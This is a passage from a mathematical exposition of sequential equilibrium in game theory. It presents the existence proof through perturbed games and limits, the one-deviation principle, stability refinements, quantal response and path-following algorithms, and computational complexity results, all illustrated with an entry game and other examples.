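Under perfect recall, the player has passed through the same information sets and taken the same actions on the way to every point in h, so own(x) is the same number throughout h. It cancels from Bayes' rule:

μ(x) = rest(x) / Σ rest(x′)

where the sum runs over all points x′ in h. The player's own earlier choices therefore have no effect on the relative likelihood of the points. Suppose, for instance, that player 2 in the entry game first decides whether to stay in the market, and stays with probability q. The probabilities of meeting a strong and a weak entrant become qs/3 and 2qw/3, and b does not change. A player who picks a or b and then forgets the choice is in a different position. That player's belief about having picked a is just the probability with which they picked it, so a change of plan also changes the belief.

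U(p) equals C plus P(h) times the player's expected payoff on reaching h, given the beliefs there. Because P(h) is positive and neither P(h) nor the beliefs depend on p, an agent's best reply is also the optimal choice at h given those beliefs.

Second, a player cannot gain by changing several actions at once if no single change helps. The choices at the player's last information sets are optimal whatever the player did earlier, because earlier choices do not affect the beliefs there. Given these choices, the ones just before them are also optimal, and so on back to the player's first move. This reasoning holds with the minimums because they apply separately at each information set. So σ* is a Nash equilibrium of the perturbed game among the original players, and each player's continuation is optimal, within the minimums, at every information set.

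The second conclusion can fail without minimum probabilities. Etessami notes that a game with perfect recall has the same perfect equilibria as its agent normal form, but not necessarily the same Nash equilibria. In the stopping example, with L again giving 3 and A known, "stop" and "R" form a Nash equilibrium between two agents because the first would get 0 by going on and the second never moves. In the perturbed game, the second agent moves with probability at least 1/m, so it plays L as often as it can. Going on then gives the first agent 3(1 − 1/m), which is at least 3/2, so it no longer wants to stop. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) point out that a finite game without perfect recall may have no perfect equilibrium.

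### The perturbed entry game

Let m be greater than 3, and suppose player 2 fights as often as possible, so that y = 1/m. Since y is below 1/3, neither type wants to enter, so both enter with only the minimum probability, 1/m. Bayes' rule then gives

b = (2/m) / (1/m + 2/m) = 2/3

This is above 1/2, so player 2 plays Fight with the highest probability allowed, 1 − 1/m. These strategies form an equilibrium of the perturbed game.

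| m | Each type enters with probability | Belief in "weak" after In | Player 2 fights with probability | Strong type expects from In | Weak type expects from In |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 2/3 | 0.75 | −0.125 | −1.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2/3 | 0.90 | −0.35 | −1.70 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2/3 | 0.99 | −0.485 | −1.97 |

The belief is the same in every row because both types enter by mistake equally often. The condition on m matters because at m = 3 player 2 must yield at least a third of the time, which is enough to make the strong type indifferent.

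Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium but does not rule out others, and this game has two more for every m above 3. In one, the strong type enters with probability 2/m, the weak type with probability 1/m, and player 2 yields with probability 1/3. In the other, the strong type enters with probability 1 − 1/m, the weak type with half that probability, and player 2 yields with probability 2/3. In both, b is 1/2 and player 2 is indifferent.

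The choice of minimums affects which equilibria exist. Suppose the weak type's minimum for In is only a quarter of the strong type's, and all other minimums stay at 1/m. If both types enter only by mistake, b is now 1/3, and player 2 wants to yield. The two equilibria with little entry disappear, leaving only the one with frequent entry. At least one equilibrium exists under any choice of positive minimums that leaves each agent at least one allowed strategy, because the fixed-point argument still works.

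None of these is an equilibrium of the original game. In the first, both types sometimes enter at a loss. In the second, the weak type does, and in the third, the strong type sometimes stays out although entering would give it a payoff of 1/2. Each of these mistakes has probability 1/m, which shrinks to zero as m grows.

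## Taking the limit and the proof by contradiction

For every whole number m at least as large as the number of actions at any information set, Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium of the perturbed game. We write σᵐ for its strategies and μᵐ for the beliefs derived from them by Bayes' rule. As m grows, the minimum probability 1/m shrinks to zero and the perturbed game approaches the original one. The rest of the proof finds an assessment that these equilibria approach and shows that it is an equilibrium of the original game.

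### A subsequence that converges

The pairs (σᵐ, μᵐ) may not converge as m grows. The perturbed entry game has three equilibria for every m above 3, and Kakutani's theorem does not determine which one we get. Suppose that player 2 yields with probability 1/m in the equilibrium for even m, and with probability 2/3 in the equilibrium for odd m. Then y alternates between these values and does not converge, but it does converge along the even values of m and along the odd values.

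This is always possible. Each pair (σᵐ, μᵐ) is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and the list has the same finite length for every m, so by the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem some subsequence of the pairs converges. For a single number, one half of the interval from 0 to 1 must contain infinitely many terms of the sequence, one half of that half must also contain infinitely many, and so on, and these shrinking intervals close in on a point. For a longer list, one repeats this for each number in turn, each time using only the terms kept so far. Manea first chooses a subsequence along which the strategies converge, then a subsequence of that one along which the beliefs also converge.

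In the limit (σ*, μ*), the probabilities at each information set still add up to 1, but the minimum on action probabilities no longer applies, so σ* may give some actions probability zero. Since every σᵐ is fully mixed, (σ*, μ*) is consistent in Kreps and Wilson's sense by construction. It remains to show that it is sequentially rational.

### Why the beliefs need their own limit

The proof takes the limit of the strategies and beliefs together because Bayes' rule applied to σ* alone does not determine beliefs at information sets that σ* reaches with probability zero. In the entry game, nobody enters under σ*, so Bayes' rule cannot recover the belief of 2/3 that results from equally frequent mistakes.

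Beliefs can also fail to converge even when strategies converge. Suppose the weak type enters with probability 1/m, and the strong type with probability 1/m when m is even and 2/m when m is odd. Both probabilities go to zero, but b alternates between 2/3 and 1/2, so the second subsequence is necessary.

*A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part II* (Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis, 2018) uses the same method for a single stage of a dynamic game, with a minimum probability ε that goes to zero. It justifies the limiting beliefs by the continuity of Bayes' rule. This step has a gap, because the rule is continuous at fully mixed strategies but the limit may not be fully mixed. In a finite game, treating the beliefs as separate coordinates with their own limit closes the gap.

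### The contradiction

Take an information set h with K actions, and consider the player who moves there. Let V(x, a; σ) be this player's expected payoff from taking action a at point x if everyone, including this player, follows σ afterwards. The value of the action at h is

W(a; σ, μ) = Σ μ(x) · V(x, a; σ)

where the sum runs over the points x in h. The value of a randomised choice is the average of the values of its actions. After In in the entry game, for example, Fight has value b and Yield has value 1 − b. W consists of sums and products only, with no division, so it is continuous in σ and μ together, even where some probabilities are zero. Let R be the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs in the game.

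1. Suppose that at h some other choice does better than σ*, given the beliefs μ*. Because a randomised choice is worth the average of its actions, some single action a does at least as well as that choice. Let c > 0 be the gain from switching to a.
2. Compute the same gain with σᵐ and μᵐ in place of σ* and μ*. By continuity, it converges to c along the subsequence, so it is at least c/2 for all large m.
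3. The perturbed game does not allow the player to choose a for certain. The nearest allowed choice gives each of the other K − 1 actions probability 1/m and gives a the rest. It departs from a with total probability (K − 1)/m, and each departure costs at most R, so it is worth at most (K − 1)R/m less than a.
4. Choose an m from the subsequence that is large enough for step 2 and also larger than 4(K − 1)R/c. The loss in step 3 is then below c/4, so the allowed choice still gains more than c/2 − c/4 = c/4 over σᵐ.
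5. In the perturbed game, the payoff of the agent at h is a constant plus P(h) times the value of its choice, and P(h) is positive. Switching to the allowed choice would therefore raise the agent's payoff by more than P(h) · c/4. But σᵐ is an equilibrium of the perturbed game, so no allowed choice can raise it. This is a contradiction.

So no single change at any information set improves on σ*, given the beliefs μ*.

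The fractions 1/2 and 1/4 are arbitrary. The proof works because the payoff loss from the minimum probabilities shrinks to zero while the supposed gain does not.

Step 5 works even if P(h) goes to zero as m grows, because P(h) is positive for every m and one value of m is enough for the contradiction. The order of the steps matters because taking the limit of payoffs for the whole game first would multiply the gain at an off-path information set by a probability that goes to zero. The gain would then vanish, and the argument would show only that σ* is a Nash equilibrium, which might still rest on an empty threat. Comparing values at h, given the beliefs there, keeps the gain at c.

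### The limit in the entry game

In one proposed limit, both types always enter, player 2 believes "weak" with probability 2/3, and player 2 yields. Fight is worth 2/3 to player 2 and Yield 1/3, so c = 1/3. Player 2 has two actions and payoffs from 0 to 2, so K = 2 and R = 2, and step 4 requires m > 24.

At m = 25, in the allowed strategies closest to the proposal, both types enter with probability 24/25 and player 2 yields with probability 24/25. Player 2's belief after In is exactly 2/3. Player 2 then expects 26/75 from this strategy, but would expect 49/75 from fighting with probability 24/25. The gain is 23/75, or about 0.31, well above the c/4 = 1/12 that the proof guarantees. The same switch raises player 2's expected payoff at every larger m, so the proposal cannot be a limit of perturbed equilibria.

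In that example player 2's information set is on the path, so the Nash condition would have been enough. Suppose instead that neither type enters, player 2 plans to yield with probability 1/3, and b is again 2/3. These strategies are a Nash equilibrium. But after In, the plan is worth 5/9 and Fight is worth 6/9, so c = 1/9 and step 4 requires m to be above 72. At m = 73, if each type enters by mistake with probability 1/73, player 2 gains about 0.107 after In by shifting as much probability to Fight as the minimum allows. The gain over the whole game is about 0.0015, which is still positive, so the strategies are not an equilibrium of the perturbed game. The same strategies pass if b is 1/2, because player 2 is then indifferent.

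In one sequence of perturbed equilibria, both types enter with probability 1/m, player 2 yields with probability 1/m, and b is always 2/3. In the limit, both types stay out, player 2 plans to fight, and b is still 2/3. This is one of the equilibria without entry found earlier for the original game.

Steps 3 and 5 also show how far each perturbed equilibrium is from optimal play without minimums. At any information set, the player loses at most (K − 1)R/m compared with the best action. In this sequence, the losses are:

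| m | Strong type's loss | Weak type's loss | Player 2's loss after In |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.17 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.0049 | 0.020 | 0.0033 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 | 0.0003 |

### From single moves to whole plans

The contradiction rules out profitable changes at a single information set. Sequential rationality also requires that a player can't profit by changing their plan at several later information sets at once. In the entry game the two requirements are equivalent, since nobody moves twice. In general, we need the one-deviation principle: if no change at a single information set is profitable, and beliefs satisfy a condition on updating, then no change to the rest of a player's plan is profitable at any information set.

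The updating condition concerns two information sets of the same player, h and a later one, h′. At h, the player has beliefs about the past and expects the others to follow their strategies. If the player would then reach h′ with positive probability by taking the actions that lead there, the belief at h′ must follow from the belief at h by Bayes' rule. Watson calls a version of this condition "minimal consistency". The condition is much weaker than the consistency of a sequential equilibrium, and it does not restrict how different players' beliefs relate to each other. Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth also showed in *The One-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality* that a weak consistency condition is enough.

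The proof works backwards. Suppose that at h the player prefers some plan σ′ to σ*. Among the player's information sets from h onwards where the two plans differ, pick a last one, h′, so that the plans agree everywhere after it. Then change σ′ to match σ* at h′.

- If σ′ gives no chance of reaching h′ from h, the change makes no difference to the payoff expected at h.
- If there is a chance of reaching h′, the updating condition ensures that the player evaluates the choice at h′ with the same belief at both points in time. No single change from σ* is profitable at h′, so going back to σ* there cannot lower the payoff expected at h.

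The revised plan is at least as good as σ′ and differs from σ* at one fewer information set. The game is finite, so repeating this step eventually turns σ′ into σ* without lowering the payoff. So σ′ is no better than σ*, which contradicts the assumption.

The limit (σ*, μ*) satisfies the updating condition. Under perfect recall, every point x′ in h′ comes after exactly one point x in h. Let t(x, x′) be the probability that chance and the other players make the moves that lead from x to x′. The player's own earlier actions cancel from the beliefs, so for every m

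μᵐ(x′) · D = μᵐ(x) · t(x, x′)

where t is computed from σᵐ, and D is the sum of the right-hand side over all points x′ in h′. There is no division in this equation, so it also holds in the limit. If D is positive there, dividing by it gives Bayes' rule. If D is zero, the player at h sees no chance of reaching h′ whatever they do, and the belief at h′ is irrelevant to the decision at h.

Without the updating condition, the principle is false. In the stopping example, the plan to stop, but choose R if you went on, passed the single-move test even though going on and choosing L would have given you a higher payoff. It passed only because you were certain of A at the first information set and of B at the second. You learn nothing about the other player's choice between your two moves, so the updating condition requires the same belief at both. If you are certain of A at the second information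 set too, L is better than R there, and the plan fails the single-move test.

One can also apply the five steps above to whole plans, not just single actions, before taking the limit, because every continuation plan in the perturbed game is already optimal among those that respect the minimums. Only the payoff loss from the minimums changes. If the player moves at most d times on any path and K is the largest number of actions at any of their information sets, this loss is at most d(K − 1)R/m, which still goes to zero.

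Cao and Dang give an easily checked version of the result. A consistent assessment is a sequential equilibrium if and only if it gives probability zero to every action that is worth less than another action at the same information set. In the entry game, checking this requires comparing two numbers at each of three information sets.

### What the theorem guarantees

The argument proves that every finite sequential game with perfect recall has at least one assessment that is both consistent and sequentially rational. Such an assessment is a sequential equilibrium, so it is also a PBE under each earlier definition that applies to the game.

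The equilibrium may involve randomising. If one player hides a coin in one hand and the other has to guess which, both players choose each hand half the time in every equilibrium. The perturbed equilibria are the same for every m, so their limit is that same equilibrium.

The theorem establishes that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is unique or a plausible prediction. The entry game has infinitely many equilibria. The proof also gives no procedure for finding one, because it does not show how to compute σᵐ or which subsequence converges.

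Each limit σ* is also a perfect equilibrium as Selten defined it, which the theorem does not mention and which is more than sequential equilibrium requires. If σ* gives an action positive probability, then σᵐ gives it a probability above 1/m for large m. The action must therefore be a best action against σᵐ itself, not only in the limit. According to Cao and Dang, Kreps and Wilson derived the existence of sequential equilibria from that of perfect equilibria.

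Manea gives a game with a sequential equilibrium that the construction cannot produce. Player 1 chooses U or D and, at the same time, player 2 chooses L or R. Each gets 1 if they choose U and L, and 0 otherwise. Choosing D and R is a sequential equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching alone. In the perturbed game, however, player 2 chooses L with probability at least 1/m, so U is strictly better than D, and by the same reasoning L is strictly better than R. Every sequence of perturbed equilibria therefore converges to U and L.

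It would find D and R if players were allowed small errors, since choosing D lowers player 1's payoff by only 1/m when player 2 chooses L that rarely. Dilmé (2024) proves a general version of this in *Sequentially Stable Outcomes*. An outcome is a probability distribution over complete courses of play. It comes from a sequential equilibrium exactly when some sequence of perturbed games has approximate equilibria whose outcomes converge to it as the permitted error goes to zero.

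Perfect equilibria can also disappear when payoffs change. In Manea's example, suppose D and R give each player 1/n instead of 0. D and R are a perfect equilibrium for every n, because D is still the better choice if player 2 chooses L by mistake rarely enough. But the larger n is, the rarer the mistakes must be, and when the payoff is 0, no positive probability is small enough. By contrast, if payoffs converge and a sequence of sequential equilibria converges with them, the limit is a sequential equilibrium of the limiting game.

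### How the minimums affect the result

The limit argument also works with minimums that differ between actions, as long as they all go to zero. In the entry game, the important quantity is the weak type's minimum probability of entering relative to the strong type's. With the other minimums kept at 1/m, the perturbed equilibria have these limits:

| Weak type's minimum relative to the strong type's | Belief if both enter only by mistake | Limits in which nobody enters | Is the equilibrium with entry a limit? |
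|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1/3 | None | Yes |
| One half | 1/2 | Player 2 yields with any probability up to 1/3, and b = 1/2 | Yes |
| Equal | 2/3 | Player 2 fights and b = 2/3, or yields with probability 1/3 and b = 1/2 | Yes |
| Four times | 8/9 | Player 2 fights and b = 8/9, or yields with probability 1/3 and b = 1/2 | Yes |

The description of the game gives no reason to prefer equal minimums to the other ratios, even though a ratio of one quarter removes every limit without entry.

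Dilmé shows the same effect in the beer–quiche game described earlier, in which player 1 is surly with probability 0.9 and otherwise wimpy. The surly type prefers beer and the wimpy type quiche, but both care twice as much about avoiding a fight. Player 2 sees the order and wants to fight only the wimpy type. The outcome in which both types order quiche and player 2 does not fight is a limit if the surly type's minimums are 1/(n + 1)² and all the others are 1/(n + 1). As n grows, nearly every mistaken order of beer comes from the wimpy type, so player 2 fights after beer, and the surly type prefers to stay with quiche.

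Now suppose the wimpy type has the smaller minimums instead. If the wimpy type orders beer only by mistake, beer is a sign of a surly player, so player 2 does not fight after beer and the surly type switches to it. The wimpy type could prevent this by ordering beer on purpose, but it has no reason to, since it already gets its favourite breakfast without a fight. The quiche outcome is therefore not a limit, and only the outcome in which both types order beer remains.

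The beer outcome is a limit whatever the minimums are. If the wimpy type's minimum for quiche is at least nine times the surly type's, someone who orders quiche by mistake is at least as likely to be wimpy as surly, so player 2 can fight. If it is less than nine times, the wimpy type orders quiche a little more often than its minimum, until the two types are equally likely after quiche. Player 2 is then indifferent and fights half the time, which makes the wimpy type indifferent between beer and quiche.

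Dilmé calls an outcome sequentially stable if it passes this test for every sequence of minimums that goes to zero, where players may again make errors that also go to zero. Every finite game has at least one such outcome, but this would not hold if errors were not allowed. Suppose player 1 chooses between two identical branches, and in each player 2 can give both players 1 or both players 0. If players optimise exactly, player 1 always picks the branch where player 2 is less likely to choose 0 by mistake, so different minimums lead to different branches and neither outcome passes every test.

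In the entry game, staying out is not sequentially stable. When the weak type's minimum is a quarter of the strong type's, there is not even an approximate equilibrium with almost no entry. If the weak type enters only by mistake, b is at most 1/3, so player 2 yields and both types want to enter. The weak type would enter on purpose only if y were about 2/3 or more, and then the strong type would enter as often as possible. The equilibrium with entry has the only sequentially stable outcome.

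Stability selects an outcome but does not determine what players would do or believe off the path. In the beer–quiche game, player 2 always fights after quiche under some minimums and fights half the time under others. Dilmé points out that the limits under different minimums may have no strategies in common, even when they have the same outcome.

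## Other proofs, and how an equilibrium is computed

Kreps and Wilson gave a shorter proof of the existence theorem, which starts from Selten's perfect equilibrium and adds the limit of the beliefs. Like the proof above, it produces only sequential equilibria that are also perfect. Later proofs start from different assumptions, and some lead to algorithms.

### Other fixed-point arguments

Chakrabarti and Topolyan (2016), in *An extensive form-based proof of the existence of sequential equilibrium*, prove Kreps and Wilson's existence theorem using only the sequential structure of the game. Topolyan (2013), in *Existence of perfect equilibria*, aimed for the stronger result that a perfect equilibrium exists, using a rule whose fixed points are exactly the perfect equilibria. Kakutani's theorem does not cover this rule, so Topolyan first had to prove a generalisation of the theorem.

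Etessami's proof uses Brouwer's theorem, which covers only continuous functions with a single output, instead of Kakutani's. Best replies jump when a player is indifferent, but a function that only moves each strategy some way towards a better one can be continuous. For player 2 in the entry game, such a function could add the gain from yielding, s/3 − 2w/3, to y and then cut off the result at 1/m and 1 − 1/m. It leaves y unchanged only if the gain is zero or y is already at the bound in the better direction. If the function leaves every agent's strategy unchanged, the strategies form an equilibrium of the perturbed game. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such strategies exist, and the limit is then taken as before.

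Another approach makes the sequential equilibria themselves the fixed points. The rule takes a consistent assessment and returns all consistent assessments whose strategies are best replies to it. The set it returns need not be convex. Suppose y is 1/3 in the entry game, so that the weak type stays out and the strong type is indifferent. If the strong type enters with positive probability, b must be 0, and if it never enters, b can be anything. On a graph of s against b, these assessments form an L. The point halfway between its two ends, where s and b are both 1/2, violates Bayes' rule.

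The L is contractible, however, meaning one can shrink it continuously to a single point (here its corner) without leaving it. Samuel Eilenberg and Deane Montgomery's 1946 fixed-point theorem requires sets to be contractible rather than convex. For general games, the proof makes the sets of best replies contractible by adding conditional probabilities to each assessment, beyond the beliefs at information sets. One can also prove that several refinements of sequential equilibrium exist by suitably restricting the rule.

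### Ignoring small payoff differences

Cao and Dang characterise sequential equilibrium with two small positive numbers, γ and ε. They consider fully mixed strategies, with beliefs derived by Bayes' rule, in which an action has probability at most ε if its expected payoff is more than γ below that of another action at the same information set. The sequential equilibria are exactly the limits of these strategies and beliefs when ε goes to zero with γ fixed, and then γ goes to zero.

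The same test defines Selten's perfect equilibrium if γ is zero from the start. In Manea's game, D and R pass the test when γ is positive, because the gain from switching falls below γ once mistakes are rare enough.

Existence can be proved directly from the definition, without Selten's theorem. Let N be the total number of actions at all information sets, and require each action to have a probability of at least ε²/N. A rule then maps each strategy profile to the set of all profiles that give a probability of at most ε to every action whose expected payoff is more than γ below the best. These sets are convex because the cap on probability is a linear inequality. The graph is closed because an action that is more than γ worse than the best remains so after a small enough change in the strategies. Kakutani's theorem therefore gives a fixed point for each γ and ε, and taking the two limits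 gives an equilibrium.

The test also finds every sequential equilibrium of a small game by hand, with no separate check of consistency. There are three cases in the entry game:

- Fight is better than Yield by more than γ. Player 2 then yields with probability at most ε, so both types lose by entering and do so with probability at most ε. For b to be high enough, the weak type's mistakes must be more than half as frequent as the strong type's. The limits are the equilibria in which player 2 fights and nobody enters.
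- Yield is better by more than γ. Both types then enter almost always, which puts b near 2/3 and makes Fight better, a contradiction.
- The two are within γ of each other, so b is close to 1/2. Going through the possible values of y gives the remaining equilibria.

### Mistakes that depend on their cost

McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, assumed that players make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In their logit model, the probability of action a at an information set is

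p(a) = exp(λ · W(a)) / Σ exp(λ · W(a′))

where the sum runs over all actions a′ there. W(a) is the value of the action given the beliefs and everyone's strategies, and λ measures the players' precision. When λ is 0, all actions are equally likely. As λ rises, the better actions become more likely. A logit equilibrium is a list of strategies that satisfies this formula at every information set. Every action has positive probability, so Bayes' rule determines all beliefs, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees an equilibrium for every λ.

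The formula implies that an action worse than another by more than γ has probability below exp(−λγ), so a logit equilibrium passes Cao and Dang's test with ε = exp(−λγ). For any fixed γ, this ε goes to zero as λ grows, so every limit of logit equilibria is a sequential equilibrium.

The entry game has exactly one logit equilibrium for each λ:

| λ | Strong type enters | Weak type enters | Belief in "weak" after In | Player 2 yields |
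|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

These converge to the equilibrium with entry and cannot converge to one without entry. If player 2 nearly always fought, the strong type would enter with probability about exp(−λ/2) and the weak type with only about exp(−2λ), because the weak type loses four times as much in a fight. An entrant would then almost certainly be strong, so player 2 would want to yield. The logit model thus selects the same outcome as Dilmé's stability test, but only because it assumes that worse mistakes are less likely.

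### Following a path to an equilibrium

The table also suggests an algorithm that starts at λ = 0, where the solution is obvious, and follows the equilibrium as λ rises. Theodore Turocy developed this method in 2010, and the game theory software Gambit includes it. Cao and Dang tried it on two games with a unique sequential equilibrium. Gambit returned 0.284830 for a probability whose exact value is 2/7, or about 0.285714. Some error is unavoidable at any finite λ. In the entry game, player 2 yields twice as often as it fights only if yielding is worth (ln 2)/λ more than fighting, which keeps b about 0.35/λ below its limit.

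Cao and Dang's own algorithm follows a different path. A parameter t falls from 1 to 0, and the agent at each information set maximises (1 − t) times its payoff minus t times a penalty for moving away from a given starting strategy. The solution is therefore the starting strategy at t = 1, and by t = 0 the agent is maximising its payoff alone. Both the penalty and the payoff at stake are proportional to the probability of reaching the information set, so the balance between them does not depend on that probability. The algorithm takes a small step along the path, corrects the error and repeats until t is below 0.00001. It returned 0.285710 in the game above.

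They tested two versions, which use different forms of the equations, on ten games of each size with random whole-number payoffs between −10 and 10. The computer had two server processors and 512 GB of memory.

| Players | Information sets | Actions at each information set | First version, average seconds | Second version, average seconds | Second version, slowest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 for player 1, 10 for the others | 102 | 36 | 61 |
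| 3 | 4 | 2 for player 1, 25 for the others | 462 | 189 | 253 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 to 5 | 92 | 29 | 63 |
| 7 | 16 | 2 to 5 | 3,785 | 2,226 | 8,207 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 227 | 65 | 97 |
| 2 | 128 | 2 | 2,093 | 681 | 1,283 |

The second version is faster on average at every size, but these are still small games. One game with seven players and 16 information sets took it more than two hours.

*A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2026) uses a variant of the logit model to compute a different refinement, normal-form perfect equilibrium, which need not be subgame-perfect. It describes strategies by the probabilities of sequences of actions. The number of sequences grows only in proportion to the size of the game tree, while the number of complete plans can grow exponentially.

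### Finding every equilibrium of a small game

Path-following returns one equilibrium. Graf, Engesser and Nebel (2024), in *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria*, find all of them by writing both requirements, sequential rationality and consistency, as polynomial equations and inequalities. In the entry game, consistency comes down to one equation:

b · s = 2(1 − b) · w

This is Bayes' rule without the division. When neither type enters, it reads 0 = 0 and leaves b free, as it should.

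Larger games need further equations. In Merotto and Wolitzky's example, where A unexpectedly moves left or right and C sees only B's action, Bayes' rule gives 0 = 0 at both of C's information sets. Consistency still requires C to hold the same belief at both, so an extra equation must set the two beliefs equal. To find all such equations, Graf and colleagues search through as many as 3^M geometric cones, where M is the number of actions plus the number of pairs of points that share an information set. A computer algebra system then solves the equations, and its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

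The output is exact, can describe infinite families of equilibria, and can leave some payoffs or chance probabilities as unknowns. The program handles small signalling games and Selten's Horse, a well-known three-player example, but Graf and colleagues say the method is infeasible for large games.

### Learning from regret

Konicki and colleagues instead compute a PBE in Bonanno's sense by adapting counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for large games such as poker. The algorithm plays the game against itself many times. At each information set it tracks regret, which is how much more each action would have earned on average than the strategy it used. Actions with higher regret become more likely in the next round, and the algorithm returns the average strategy over all rounds.

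The new version calculates regret from the beliefs at each information set and updates the beliefs after every round. It uses Bayes' rule on the path, while off the path it builds a plausibility order and divides the probability equally among the most plausible points. In the entry game, for instance, if it ranks entry by the two types as equally plausible, b is 1/2, which is one of many permissible beliefs.

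For two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, Konicki and colleagues prove that the regret at every information set goes to zero at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. They have no such proof for other games, so they tested about 2,000 two-player games derived from a card game in which neither player sees the card. With payoffs of around 10 in magnitude, the largest regret at any information set averaged about 0.010 to 0.011 after 500 rounds and 0.007 to 0.010 after 5,000. A decline proportional to 1/√T would have reduced regret by about two-thirds, but regret fell by only 30% in the smaller games and 15% in the larger ones. The computed strategies were close to an equilibrium, but the tests give little sign that they converge to an exact one.

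Running times were of the same order as for the ordinary algorithm, which ignores beliefs. Konicki and colleagues used both algorithms to decide which strategies to add to simplified models of larger games. The refined equilibrium mostly led to better models in a card game with many hidden moves. It had no clear advantage in a bargaining game, where most information sets in the models contained a single point.

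### Existence does not make an equilibrium easy to find

No computation is needed to decide whether a finite game with perfect recall has a sequential equilibrium, since the answer is always yes. Finding one can be hard. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time is at most a fixed power of the input's size. Two classes of search problems are important here, and every problem in them has a solution:

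- PPAD contains problems whose solution lies at the end of a path from a known starting point. The path may be exponentially long.
- FIXPₐ contains problems that ask for a point within a given distance of a fixed point of a function built from arithmetic operations, maxima and minima.

A problem is complete for a class if it is as hard as any problem in it. No known algorithm solves the complete problems of either class in polynomial time. Etessami's results, together with earlier ones that Etessami reviews, give the following picture for games with perfect recall:

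| Game | What to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One player | An optimal plan | Polynomial time |
| Any number of players, no hidden information | A subgame-perfect equilibrium | Polynomial time |
| Two players, zero-sum | A Nash equilibrium | Polynomial time |
| Two players | A Nash equilibrium | PPAD-complete |
| Three or more players | Strategies that nobody can improve by more than δ in any subgame | PPAD-complete |
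| Three or more players | An assessment within δ of a sequential equilibrium | FIXPₐ-complete |

The last two rows differ because strategies can be almost optimal without being near any equilibrium. With three or more players, the exact probabilities may be irrational, so an algorithm can only approximate them. Approximating a Nash equilibrium is FIXPₐ-complete too, which is why Etessami writes that "perfection comes at no extra cost in complexity".

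The same pattern holds for stronger refinements. *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (2014), by Etessami, Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, covers perfect equilibria of one-shot games. *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* (2021) covers a refinement of sequential equilibrium in game trees. In both cases, computing an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players, and approximating one is FIXPₐ-complete for more. The same is true of proper equilibrium, Roger Myerson's still stricter concept, in one-shot games. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) addresses game trees, where the question had been open for two decades.

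Solving a perturbed game with a large m may not find an equilibrium of the original game either. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) shows that getting close to a perfect equilibrium can require minimum probabilities that are doubly exponentially small in the size of the game, even in three-player potential games, where a single function tracks every player's gain from changing strategy.

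Finding a particular equilibrium is harder still. Cao and Dang point out that finding the endpoint of a path like theirs is PSPACE-complete in the worst case, so it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Even in one-shot games with two players, finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP.

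## Where the existence argument stops working

The existence proof assumes a finite game tree, perfect recall and players who may use any behaviour strategy. If any one of these assumptions fails, a step of the proof also fails, and some games have no equilibrium of the required kind.

### A continuum of actions

With a continuum of actions, players can no longer give every action a positive minimum probability. No matter how they tremble, they reach some information sets with probability zero, and Bayes' rule does not determine beliefs there.

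When the existence argument fails, allowing only a finite grid of actions, finding an equilibrium, and then making the grid finer can give the wrong answer. Myerson and Reny (2020) give an example in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games*. Chance draws a number θ, equal to 1 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 3/4. Player 1 chooses x between 0 and 1 without seeing θ. Player 2 sees only x^θ, which is either x or x², and guesses θ. Player 2 gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Player 1 gets 1 whenever Player 2 guesses that θ is 1.

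Suppose player 1 may choose only 0, 1/2 or 1. The numbers 0 and 1 are their own squares, so player 2 learns nothing about θ from seeing either one and guesses "2". If player 1 chooses 1/2, player 2 sees 1/2 or 1/4, works out θ, and guesses "1" a quarter of the time. Player 1 therefore chooses 1/2 and gets a payoff of 1/4. The payoff is the same on every finite grid with at least one number strictly between 0 and 1, so it is still 1/4 in the limit.

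With the whole interval available, player 1 could switch from 1/2 to √(1/2), or about 0.71. When θ is 2, player 2 would then see 1/2 and guess "1", so player 1 would get at least 3/4. Player 1 gets 0 in every Nash equilibrium of the infinite game. Let Q be the least upper bound, over all signals, on the probability that player 2 guesses "1".

- Player 1 can choose x so that x² is a signal after which this probability is as close to Q as desired. Player 1's equilibrium payoff is therefore at least 3Q/4.
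- Player 2 could always guess "2" and be right with probability 3/4. To do as well, player 2 must guess "1" correctly at least as often as wrongly. Correct guesses of "1" have probability at most Q/4, so all guesses of "1" together have probability at most Q/2, and this is player 1's payoff.

Both can hold only if Q is 0.

### When information jumps

Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, trace such failures to information that changes abruptly with actions. Their simplest example has no Nash equilibrium. Player 1 chooses a number a from 0 to 1 and pays that amount, while player 2 picks 0 or 1. Player 1 then sees the product of the two numbers and guesses player 2's pick, losing 1 to player 2 if the guess is wrong. Any positive a reveals the pick, so player 1 would prefer a smaller positive number. But if a is 0, the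 product is always 0 and reveals nothing. Player 2 can then make player 1 guess wrong half the time, so player 1 would do better by choosing a small positive number.

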